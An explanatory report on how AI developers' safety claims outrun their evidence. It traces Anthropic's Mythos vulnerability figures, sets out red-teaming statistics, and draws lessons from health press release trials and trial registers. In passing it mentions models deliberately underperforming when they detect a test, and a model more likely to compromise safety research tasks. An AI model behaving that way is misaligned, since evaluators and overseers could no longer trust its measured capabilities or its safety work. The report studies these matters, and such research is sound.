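# Institutional checks against overclaiming in AI developers' safety communications

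## What developers claim about safety, and how a claim outruns its evidence

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish their own accounts of the results, which outsiders largely rely on to judge the models. An overclaim is a statement stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence offered for it. It may reassure readers, as when a developer says a model cannot help an attacker, or impress them, as when a developer says a model beats every human expert.

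Institutional checks are arrangements that make overclaims harder to publish or easier to catch. A researcher may have to register what a test will measure before running it, an outside reviewer may read the evidence before release, or a regulator may penalize a false statement. Medicine has relied on such checks for decades. AI developers began trying a few in the mid-2020s.

### The documents and their readers

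A safety communication is anything a developer publishes about the risks, safeguards or capabilities of its models, including blog posts. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer releases with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers say "model card" instead, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses "model report" for both. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that publish them.

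A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. A threshold is the capability level that triggers further safeguards or reporting. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Developers revise these documents, and *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* dates the versions it covers to April 2025, May 2026 and April 2026 respectively. A risk report is a written argument, covering several models, that a named risk is at a stated level. Anthropic issued one in February 2026. Announcements are launch pages, posts and press statements. They are short and probably reach far more people than the other documents.

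Developers write their own safety documents, and for years little besides their own promises required them to do so. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no system card with it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the missing card broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

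Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need to know whether the safeguards a developer promises exist. Public documents rarely give them enough detail to tell the exact conditions under which a test ran, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Several of these researchers work at organizations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in that conclusion, but any reader can see that the documents lack this detail.

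### One claim, from test to headline

Samadi (2026) observes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a test score matters little until a developer turns it into a statement about capability or risk. Readers can follow one such translation almost word by word in Anthropic's April 7, 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the model back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

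The test result comes from a technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The team had the model search the source code of many programs for security flaws and rate the severity of each. Outside contractors then checked 198 of its reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

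Carlini and colleagues then wrote that "if these results hold consistently for our remaining findings," Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The extrapolation is fairly worded, but it depends on the 198 reports resembling the others, and Anthropic's practice was to send the highest-severity bugs to the human checkers. The same passage opens by stating without qualification that the company had "identified thousands" of such vulnerabilities, so some of the added strength was already in the technical post, a paragraph above the caveat.

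*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement page for general readers, published the same day, omits both the condition and the 198 reviews. Instead of "would have", it says the model "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", with at least a few in each of the major operating systems and browsers. Further down the page, Anthropic describes the finding more broadly, as thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, many of them critical, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". A hurried reader could take that to mean thousands in each.

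Fortune (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic but left out a condition that the announcement had already dropped. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the model had found "critical faults" in every widely used operating system and browser, a stronger claim than high-severity ones, although the article also covered experts' doubts at length. Skeptics overstated their case too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* usefully traced the "thousands" back to the 198 reviews. But its subheading described many of the bugs as old or "impossible to exploit", whereas Carlini and colleagues had written that one particular bug would be challenging to exploit.

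Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by May 22 the model had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and confirmed 62.4%, or 1,094, as high or critical. The company applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings to project a total of nearly 3,900, so the earlier claim of "thousands" looks about right. However, the model's severity ratings were less accurate than in April. At April's rate of 89%, the projection would have been about 5,500.

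Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for these findings listed 37,966 candidates on November 2. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, and software maintainers had patched 629. Those figures include bugs of every severity and finds by other Claude models, so they cannot settle the April claim, but they make it hard to dismiss the claim as pure invention. In April, Anthropic presented a forecast as a count, which was an overclaim even if the forecast turns out to be roughly true.

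### Forms of overclaim

A developer can leave out uncertainty by dropping a condition, as Anthropic did, or by reporting a score without its margin of error. Reed and colleagues compared how three developers reported results from the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but OpenAI's system card for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 did not. Without an interval, a reader cannot tell whether a gap of a few points between two models reflects a real difference.

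A claim can also go beyond what was tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had early access to Mythos Preview and found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. The institute also acknowledged that its test systems lacked many defenses that real ones have. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this in Scientific American to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Saying that the model can break into 73% of company networks would therefore be an overclaim.

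Selective reporting is harder to see from outside, because each published sentence may be accurate. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, criticized Anthropic for showing "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without the model's rate of false alarms. Anthropic did publish a rate in May, for the findings that people had checked. Playing down a result can have much the same effect as omitting it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, noted that the UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included that result in the card but, in the Simula researchers' judgment, reported it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for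 GPT-5.5.

A safety claim can also depend on which version of a test the developer uses. OpenAI's system card for o3 gave its score on the virology test as 59%, the same as the older model o1, which suggests no progress in a dangerous skill. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have hit a ceiling. OpenAI did disclose which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder one only after the card came out, so the card could mislead readers without anyone having acted in bad faith. Outside scorers have often found that published test reports don't adequately support their conclusions.

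The remaining form, reading an absence of evidence as evidence of safety, deserves some arithmetic.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a developer asks testers to get past a model's safeguards, and all 300 of their independent attempts fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A run like this would therefore be quite surprising if the true success rate were above 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no event. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

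The rule has long been used in drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it when a trial of more than 30 patients finds no cases of a side effect, and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that the drug does not cause the side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and finds that at least 299 clean prompts are needed to rule out a 1% rate of harm at this standard.

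*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries. At a rate of 1%, ten million similar attempts would include 100,000 successful ones. This is an upper limit, since the true rate could be far lower or even zero, and the 300 attempts are too few to show which. To lower the limit to 100 successful attempts, the testers would need 300,000 attempts without a single failure of the safeguards.

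This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that test attempts resemble real ones. Both assumptions favor the developer. If the testers wrote only 30 prompts and tried each ten times, and the model reacted the same way to each prompt every time, they have 30 independent trials and the bound rises to about 10%. Real attackers also adapt, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. Kaur adds that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

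If 300 independent attempts to bypass its safeguards all fail, a developer can say it is 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 real attempts would succeed, provided real attempts are like the ones tested. This result does not justify the broader claim that the safeguards prevent misuse.

Clean results have some value, as Kaur argues at some length. If one model produces harmful output 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the worse model is only about 7% as likely as the better one to get through 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark, with no harmful output. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that a model is the better of the two. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the figure rises to 77%, so a clean result barely separates them. A modest test can thus provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, and catastrophic failures may well be rare.

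### Reasons to understate danger, and to overstate it

Developers have an obvious incentive to understate dangerous capabilities, because reporting one may mean crossing a threshold in their own framework, having to add expensive safeguards, delaying a product and attracting regulators' attention.

Developers can also be tempted to overstate danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, and *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article in The Decoder, recalls that part of the research community dismissed the decision. Martin remarked about Mythos that organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that Anthropic's warnings were credible because withholding the model meant giving up enormous revenue. *Against Credulous AI Hype*,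 a forum post, replies that the company might have been building excitement for a product that was not ready to sell. The later vulnerability counts weaken the idea that the excitement had little basis, but they leave the question of motive open. An effective check does not need to answer that question, because whether the evidence supports a claim does not depend on what the writer hoped to gain.

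### When a check can act

One check is for the developer to record, before anyone knows the results, its question, its measure and the result that would change its mind. It then can't quietly replace a hard test with an easier one or report only the tests that went well. In the Mythos case, the developer could have set in advance how to choose the 198 reports.

An institutional check can act between the results and publication, when a reviewer compares the draft with the evidence. A sentence is easiest to correct at this stage. Someone comparing Anthropic's two texts on the morning of April 7 could have put the missing "if" back into the announcement. But the developer usually decides who sees the draft and what happens to their comments.

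A check can also act after publication, when outsiders rerun tests or score reports, developers issue corrections, and authorities enforce laws against false statements. Developers can prepare for this stage, as Carlini and colleagues did by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of bug reports they could not yet disclose. Anyone can later use the hashes to confirm that a report existed and that nobody has altered it since. A late check can draw on more evidence, but many readers of the original headline will never see its result. When Anthropic published its fuller counts in May, SecurityWeek put the word "potential" in its headline, a qualification missing from the announcement six weeks earlier.

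## Health press releases: experiments on reducing exaggeration

Late corrections miss many readers, so the wording of the original announcement matters. The best evidence on changing that wording comes from health research, where universities and scientific journals promote new studies through press releases that journalists rely on heavily. During the 2010s, a research group at Cardiff University compared press releases with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed, then persuaded nine press offices to let it experiment on their drafts.

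### How closely the news follows the press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with 668 news stories about the same findings. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article, and looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, a stronger causal claim from research that had found only a correlation, and a conclusion about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks higher than "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", and the same claim without "might" ranks higher still.

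| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Each row covers only the releases where that kind of exaggeration was possible, such as the 182 about correlational research. For causal claims, 81% of news stories were exaggerated after an exaggerated release, compared with 18% after an accurate one, so exaggeration was between four and five times as common. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Dividing the odds of exaggeration after an exaggerated release (81 to 19) by the odds after an accurate one (18 to 82) gives an odds ratio of about 20.

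These figures do not prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because a vague sentence in a journal article could mislead the press officer and the journalist separately. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this but point to other evidence that reporters take much of their science news from press releases. They also put most of the responsibility on scientists, who normally help draft a university's release and approve it.

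Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Among releases on correlational research, 57% of those with exaggerated claims got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gaps for advice and animal research were also about seven points. All three differences favored exaggeration, but none was statistically significant, and the margins of error include an advantage of just over 20 points. A press officer who believed that hype works would have no strong reason to change their mind based on this study alone.

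### Caveats in the release and in the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the analysis on 534 press releases from eight leading journals, including the Lancet, Nature and Science. Exaggeration was less common than in the university releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, but news stories again tended to match the releases. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%), though this second difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

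The team then pooled the 996 university and journal releases to study caveats, which are sentences that limit a claim, such as a warning that the research cannot establish cause and effect. Only 14% of the releases on correlational research had such a warning. Journalists evidently do not routinely remove caveats. When a release included one about cause and effect, 46% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not, so the odds of a story including one were about eight times higher. For caveats about health advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

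Releases with caveats about causal claims also got more coverage, 63% against 47% for those without. Releases with caveats about advice got slightly less, 48% against 56%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These figures don't show that the caveats caused the extra coverage, since press officers may add them mainly to stories they already expect to do well. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if every release had one, and say that only an experiment could settle the matter.

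Before publishing its experiment, the group tested its original findings on new data. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every item. News stories exaggerated causal claims in 82% of cases when the release did and 16% when it did not, nearly identical to the 2011 results. The result for animal research also held, at 72% and 9%.

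News stories exaggerated advice less often after an exaggerated release (49%) than after an accurate one (60%). Bratton and colleagues attribute this to their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer sensibly adds that people should not overindulge, the coding scheme counts the addition as exaggerated advice.

The replication also found that the share of releases describing animal research as if it applied to humans fell from 36% to 21%, a change the team had not engineered. Bratton and colleagues think the likely reason is a concordat that most of the universities signed from 2014 onward, promising to mention animal research openly in their press releases. Some press officers had previously been vague about animal research to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. If that explanation is right, a shared public commitment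 to a specific rule did more than general advice to be accurate.

As before, the Cardiff team found no significant link between exaggeration and coverage. However, Bratton and colleagues describe a study by Schat and colleagues (2018) of 129 health press releases from Dutch universities, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The confidence interval, from 1.02 to 2.04, only just excludes no effect. Still, Schat and colleagues were independent of the Cardiff group and asked almost the same question, so their result is a reason for some caution about claiming that exaggeration never increases coverage.

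### The trial at nine press offices

Unlike these researchers, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of changing press releases, in a randomized trial reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices at universities, journals and research funders sent the team their health-related releases just before publication, and the final analysis included 312 of them. The team registered its protocol in advance and used random numbers to decide which suggested changes each release would get.

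One suggestion was to match the strength of the headline and main claims to the study's design. A release about an experiment could say that drinking wine increases cancer risk, but one about an observational study had to use cautious wording, such as "may increase" or "is associated with". The other suggestion was to add a sentence about what the design could show, for instance that nobody can conclude from an observational study that wine caused the extra cancers. The team assigned 64 releases to the wording change, 79 to the added sentence, 80 to both and 89 to a control group, for which it suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

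Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion, so not every release went out as assigned. Of the 144 releases due for the wording change, 55 already had main claims that matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The team suggested changes to the remaining 59, and press offices adopted them in 35. They were less willing to change headlines, accepting 9 of 22 suggestions. Of the 159 releases due for the added sentence, 48 already had one, and press offices accepted it for 66 and rejected it for 45. In all, 90 of 144 releases went out with the assigned kind of wording in their main claims, and 114 of 159 with the assigned kind of sentence.

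Those are respectable numbers, but releases in the other groups had improved too. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the offices' releases about observational research had an explicit caveat about cause and effect. During the trial, over 30% of drafts had one before the team suggested any changes. The press officers may have written more carefully because they knew researchers were reading, or their offices may have joined the trial because they were already changing. Either way, the groups ended up much alike. Adams and colleagues estimate that 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups assigned to the wording change, and 82% in the other groups. For the added sentence, they estimate 40% and 17%. These estimates adjust for differences between press offices, which puts the 40% well below the raw count.

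An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what the press offices then did. Here, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the groups assigned to the wording change, against 52% in the others, a small but statistically significant gain. The whole gain came from the releases assigned to both changes, for which 62% of headlines matched the evidence. With the wording change alone, 49% did, slightly below the control group's 52%. The trial was too small to test such combinations reliably and the 49% may be noise, but it gives little reason to use the wording change on its own. The differences for main claims in the news (62% against 60%) and for statements about causality (15% against 10%) were not significant.

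The gaps are far larger in an as-treated analysis, which sorts releases by the text journalists received rather than by assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it did not. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. When the release included a statement about whether the study could show causation, 20% of news stories included one too, compared with under 1% when it did not.

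The as-treated figures are more striking but weaker as evidence, because press officers had a lot of influence over which releases ended up cautious. An officer who accepts a caveat may work for a more careful institution, or may deal with reporters who would have been careful anyway. Randomization evens out such differences, but the as-treated analysis sorts releases by their final text, which reintroduces them, so the result is a correlation. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that the mechanism is clear in this case, since journalists read press releases.

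The randomized results are about what one would expect from the as-treated results if the wording of releases carries through to the news. If wording accounts for the whole 28-point as-treated gap for main claims, the news should differ by about 2.5 points between the randomized groups, because releases assigned to the wording change were only 9 points more likely to have matched claims, and 9% of 28 is about 2.5. The trial found 2. The same calculation for the added sentence gives about 4.5 points, and the trial found 5. However, a trial of this size cannot reliably distinguish differences that small from zero.

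Neither analysis found that caution reduced news coverage. In the intention-to-treat comparison, 55% of releases made the news whether or not they were assigned the wording change, as did 53% of those assigned the added sentence and 56% of those not assigned it. The confidence intervals still allow for a drop of about nine percentage points from the wording change and six from the added sentence. The groups' releases were also so similar by the end that this comparison would miss much of any real drop in coverage. In the as-treated comparison, releases with matched claims made the news about as often as the others, and those with the added sentence did so more often (66% against 52%), but the same doubts about cause apply as before.

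Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested newsworthiness by giving trainee journalists press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither appeared to affect which stories the trainees picked. When asked for their reasons, the trainees most often mentioned the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. In three other experiments, readers judged news reports with caveats to be more cautious but no less interesting. Trainees may choose differently from working editors, but the researchers had complete control over the wording, which the team working with the nine press offices did not.

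### The fall in exaggeration after 2014

Press officers had become more careful without any prompting, so publicity about the problem may have been enough to change some habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015. The first Cardiff paper came out between those periods, in December 2014. They used the same 20 universities and added the BMJ, which had published the Cardiff paper. They kept 98 releases about correlational research where the journal article had not already overstated its case.

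Causal overstatements fell from 28% of these releases to 13%. In the news they fell from 30% to 20%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculate that the change in press releases alone should have lowered the news rate to about 22%, so the drop in the news probably missed significance because the sample was small.

The cause of the fall is uncertain. The team had no comparison group of press offices that had never heard of the paper. Other people were scrutinizing health news at the time, and staff turnover can change how an office writes. The rate in 2011 was 19% on a similar definition, so 2014 may have been a bad year and the fall a return to normal. The numbers are also small. If the 98 releases were split evenly between the two years, the drop amounts to about seven releases. The researchers were also judging the influence of their own group's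 work, although they removed all references to the year from the texts before coding them.

### Asking authors to remove spin

A press officer can do little about a claim that the journal article already overstates. Bratton and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the peer-reviewed articles on correlational research in their sample made causal claims. Medical researchers call reporting spin when it makes a treatment or test look better than the results justify.

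Spin affects even expert readers. Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians the abstract of a cancer trial that had found no significant effect on its main measure, half of them in a version with spin and half in a version without. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that those who read the spin rated the treatment's benefit more highly, even though the participants ran trials, wrote them up or reviewed grant applications. Hilda Bastian notes in PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle* that this group was also keener to read the full paper.

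Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized trial at the journal BMJ Open to test whether asking authors to remove spin would reduce it. According to MiRoR (2024), the doctoral research program behind the trial, authors in one group received extra instructions with their peer reviewers' comments, inviting them to check the abstract of their revised manuscript for spin and remove it. The researchers then assessed whether the revised abstract's conclusion still contained spin. The instructions had no significant effect, and a bulletin from the BMJ's publisher titled its notice of the trial *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*.

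One plausible explanation is that authors do not recognize their own spin. In response to advice to delete "linguistic spin", Bastian asks how likely the person who wrote it is to detect it. Another trial at BMJ Open went better. According to MiRoR, authors were told where their manuscripts did not match the reporting checklists they had filled in. The researchers concluded that this may significantly improve the transparency and accuracy of published trials. The trial measured adherence to reporting guidelines, not spin, so the comparison is loose. But the Cardiff team also proposed exact words, and press offices accepted nearly 60% of its suggestions for main claims and added sentences. People seem to correct a specific fault more readily than they respond to a general appeal.

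### From health research to AI announcements

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview left out a condition, and Fortune's report left out the same one, which fits the Cardiff pattern. This is only one example, but AI reporters work under similar time pressure and often have no other source on launch day, so a developer's announcement probably shapes the news at least as much as a university's press release does.

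Caveats may also reduce an AI developer's coverage less than a university's. The trainees in Bott and colleagues' study chose stories by topic and audience, and a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic is a topic that interests a large audience. It seems very unlikely that an editor would drop the Mythos story because the announcement included the words "if these results hold". Caveats may reduce reach more on social media, where developers promote their models heavily, because posts that express more uncertainty about scientific findings tend to get fewer shares.

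Who states the caveat may also matter. According to Torres Vera's summary in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Ratcliff and Wicke (2022) found that audiences saw scientists as more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty in their own work, but trusted the study less when outside scientists raised it. If people react to AI companies the same way, a developer has a selfish reason to publish the limits of its evidence before its critics do.

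The biggest difference is that an AI company is selling the product its announcement describes, whereas a university hopes for prestige from a press release. The Cardiff researchers measured news coverage, so their results don't show whether caveats would put off customers or investors, or help a rival whose launch page has none. Even the press offices in the trial, which had volunteered and had nothing to sell, rejected about 40% of the suggestions for main claims and most of those for headlines.

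Most people hear about health studies from the news and never open the journal article, but software developers, security staff and policymakers often go straight to an AI developer's launch page or system card. No journalist adds or removes caveats for these readers, so the AI developer's own wording matters even more, and a count of news stories would miss most of its effect.

Overclaims are harder to measure in AI as well. The Cardiff coders could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed article and sort most studies into experimental and observational. The technical document behind an AI announcement comes from the same company, often on the same day and without outside review. Comparing the two texts would catch a condition the announcement left out, but not a claim that was already too strong in the technical document, such as Anthropic's unqualified "identified thousands". Health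 advice was difficult to code, which suggests that even a careful team would need several attempts to reach a workable definition.

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of wording in AI announcements. Repeating the nine-office trial with AI developers would be unlikely to give a clear answer, because 312 releases were too few and the leading developers publish far fewer major safety documents than that in a year. Randomizing readers, as Bott's and Boutron's teams did, would be easier and would not require any developer's agreement. Researchers could give journalists or policymakers the same announcement with or without its conditions, then ask what they would report and how dangerous they think the model is.

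## Trial registers and Registered Reports: recording claims before results

Careful wording helps little if researchers picked the result they report from a larger set. Medicine's main defense against such selection is the trial register, a public database in which researchers describe a clinical trial before they know the results.

### What a trial register makes visible

The best-known register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 after a 1997 US law required researchers to register certain trials. By 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors had made registration a condition of publication (Chambers and Tzavella, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, 2022). An entry gives the trial's purpose, design, locations, rules on who can take part, and outcomes, which are what the researchers will measure, such as deaths within five years. Researchers must say which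 outcomes are primary, meaning they decide whether the treatment worked, and which are secondary. The register dates each entry and keeps old versions, so readers can see the original plan and any later changes.

A register entry stays visible even if the researchers never publish, which makes failed trials harder to hide. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that researchers publish 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative results. If 100 trials split evenly between success and failure, a reader would find 49 positive papers and 24 negative ones, and might think the drugs had worked in two trials out of three. The register would still list the 27 unpublished trials.

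Registers also expose outcome switching, where researchers report a different measure of success from the one they planned. Even if a treatment does nothing, each outcome has about a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but a researcher who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results still has a much better than 5% chance of a "positive" trial.

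### Large heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

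Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, successful trials might have looked almost as common as before. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't say which outcome was primary.

Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments probably doesn't explain the difference. Industry helped pay for or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, if anything. Unpublished trials can't explain much either, since researchers eventually publish nearly all trials of this size.

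Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care has improved, so a new drug can add less benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because every trial after 2000 had registered and none before had, nobody can separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around that time. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so many of them probably registered partway through. Kaplan and Irvin do not say that registration caused the drop. Registration probably caused some of the drop, but a fall from 57% to 8% is far too large to attribute to registration alone on this evidence.

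### How journals responded to switched outcomes

A register is only useful if someone compares the entry with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) if a version from before the trial was public, and with the register entry if not. CONSORT, reporting guidelines that listed all five journals as supporters, allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so in the paper, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

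A team compared the planned outcomes of 67 trials with the reported ones and found at least one discrepancy in 58 trials. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. The team sent the journals a short factual letter about each of the 58 trials.

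| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The BMJ published the two letters it received only as online comments. The Lancet took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The New England Journal rejected every letter. Its trials did best on primary outcomes but reported fewer than half of their planned secondary outcomes.

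JAMA's editors replied that inaccuracies in a register were mainly a matter for the people who run it. The New England Journal's editors said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the register and protocol, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals cited lack of space, although their papers had included outcomes that were not planned in advance. Editors at the Annals objected that advance planning "is not an altar at which to worship". The New England Journal also gave reporters a list of errors it said the team had made on one trial, but in that list its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

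The editors had a point about what the discrepancies mean. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether a switched outcome changed a trial's conclusion, and the Annals said that it had reviewed the material and found nothing that would. A trial can fail this check because someone forgot to report a secondary measure of no clinical interest. Register entries can also be poor. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. But the team also cites a 2015 review of earlier research, in which eight studies had checked whether switching favored significant results. It had done so in half of the trials, which is too often for careless record-keeping to explain.

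### Registered Reports

Psychologists took the idea further with Registered Reports, in which researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The researchers can add analyses they thought of later but must label them. Reviewers may not reopen the argument about methods when they see the finished paper, so they can't apply a stricter standard because the result is disappointing. The journal Cortex launched the modern format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

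*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists cannot be right about 96% of what they test, especially with the small samples many of them use, so something was filtering the ordinary papers in favor of positive results.

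The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Chambers and Tzavella favor the format, which Chambers helped create, but they point out that researchers with a guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who would have reported honestly anyway. Scheel and colleagues also counted partly supported hypotheses as positive, which may have raised the figure for ordinary papers.

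Evidence from parapsychology helps assess the first of these explanations. From 1976 to 1992, the European Journal of Parapsychology published an early form of Registered Report alongside ordinary papers. Wiseman and colleagues (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in the ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in the Registered Reports. If psychic powers do not exist, luck alone should make about 5% of such tests significant, and the confidence interval for the Registered Reports (4.0% to 16.8%) includes that figure. Risky ideas can't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of paper, since psychic powers are about equally unlikely in both, but more careful authors still could.

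Recording a plan without any review seems to do much less. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. They expected a difference in the share of positive results but found none, with averages of 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, so writing the plan down may have improved the research in other ways. The team counted every hypothesis, not just the first, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Scheel's.

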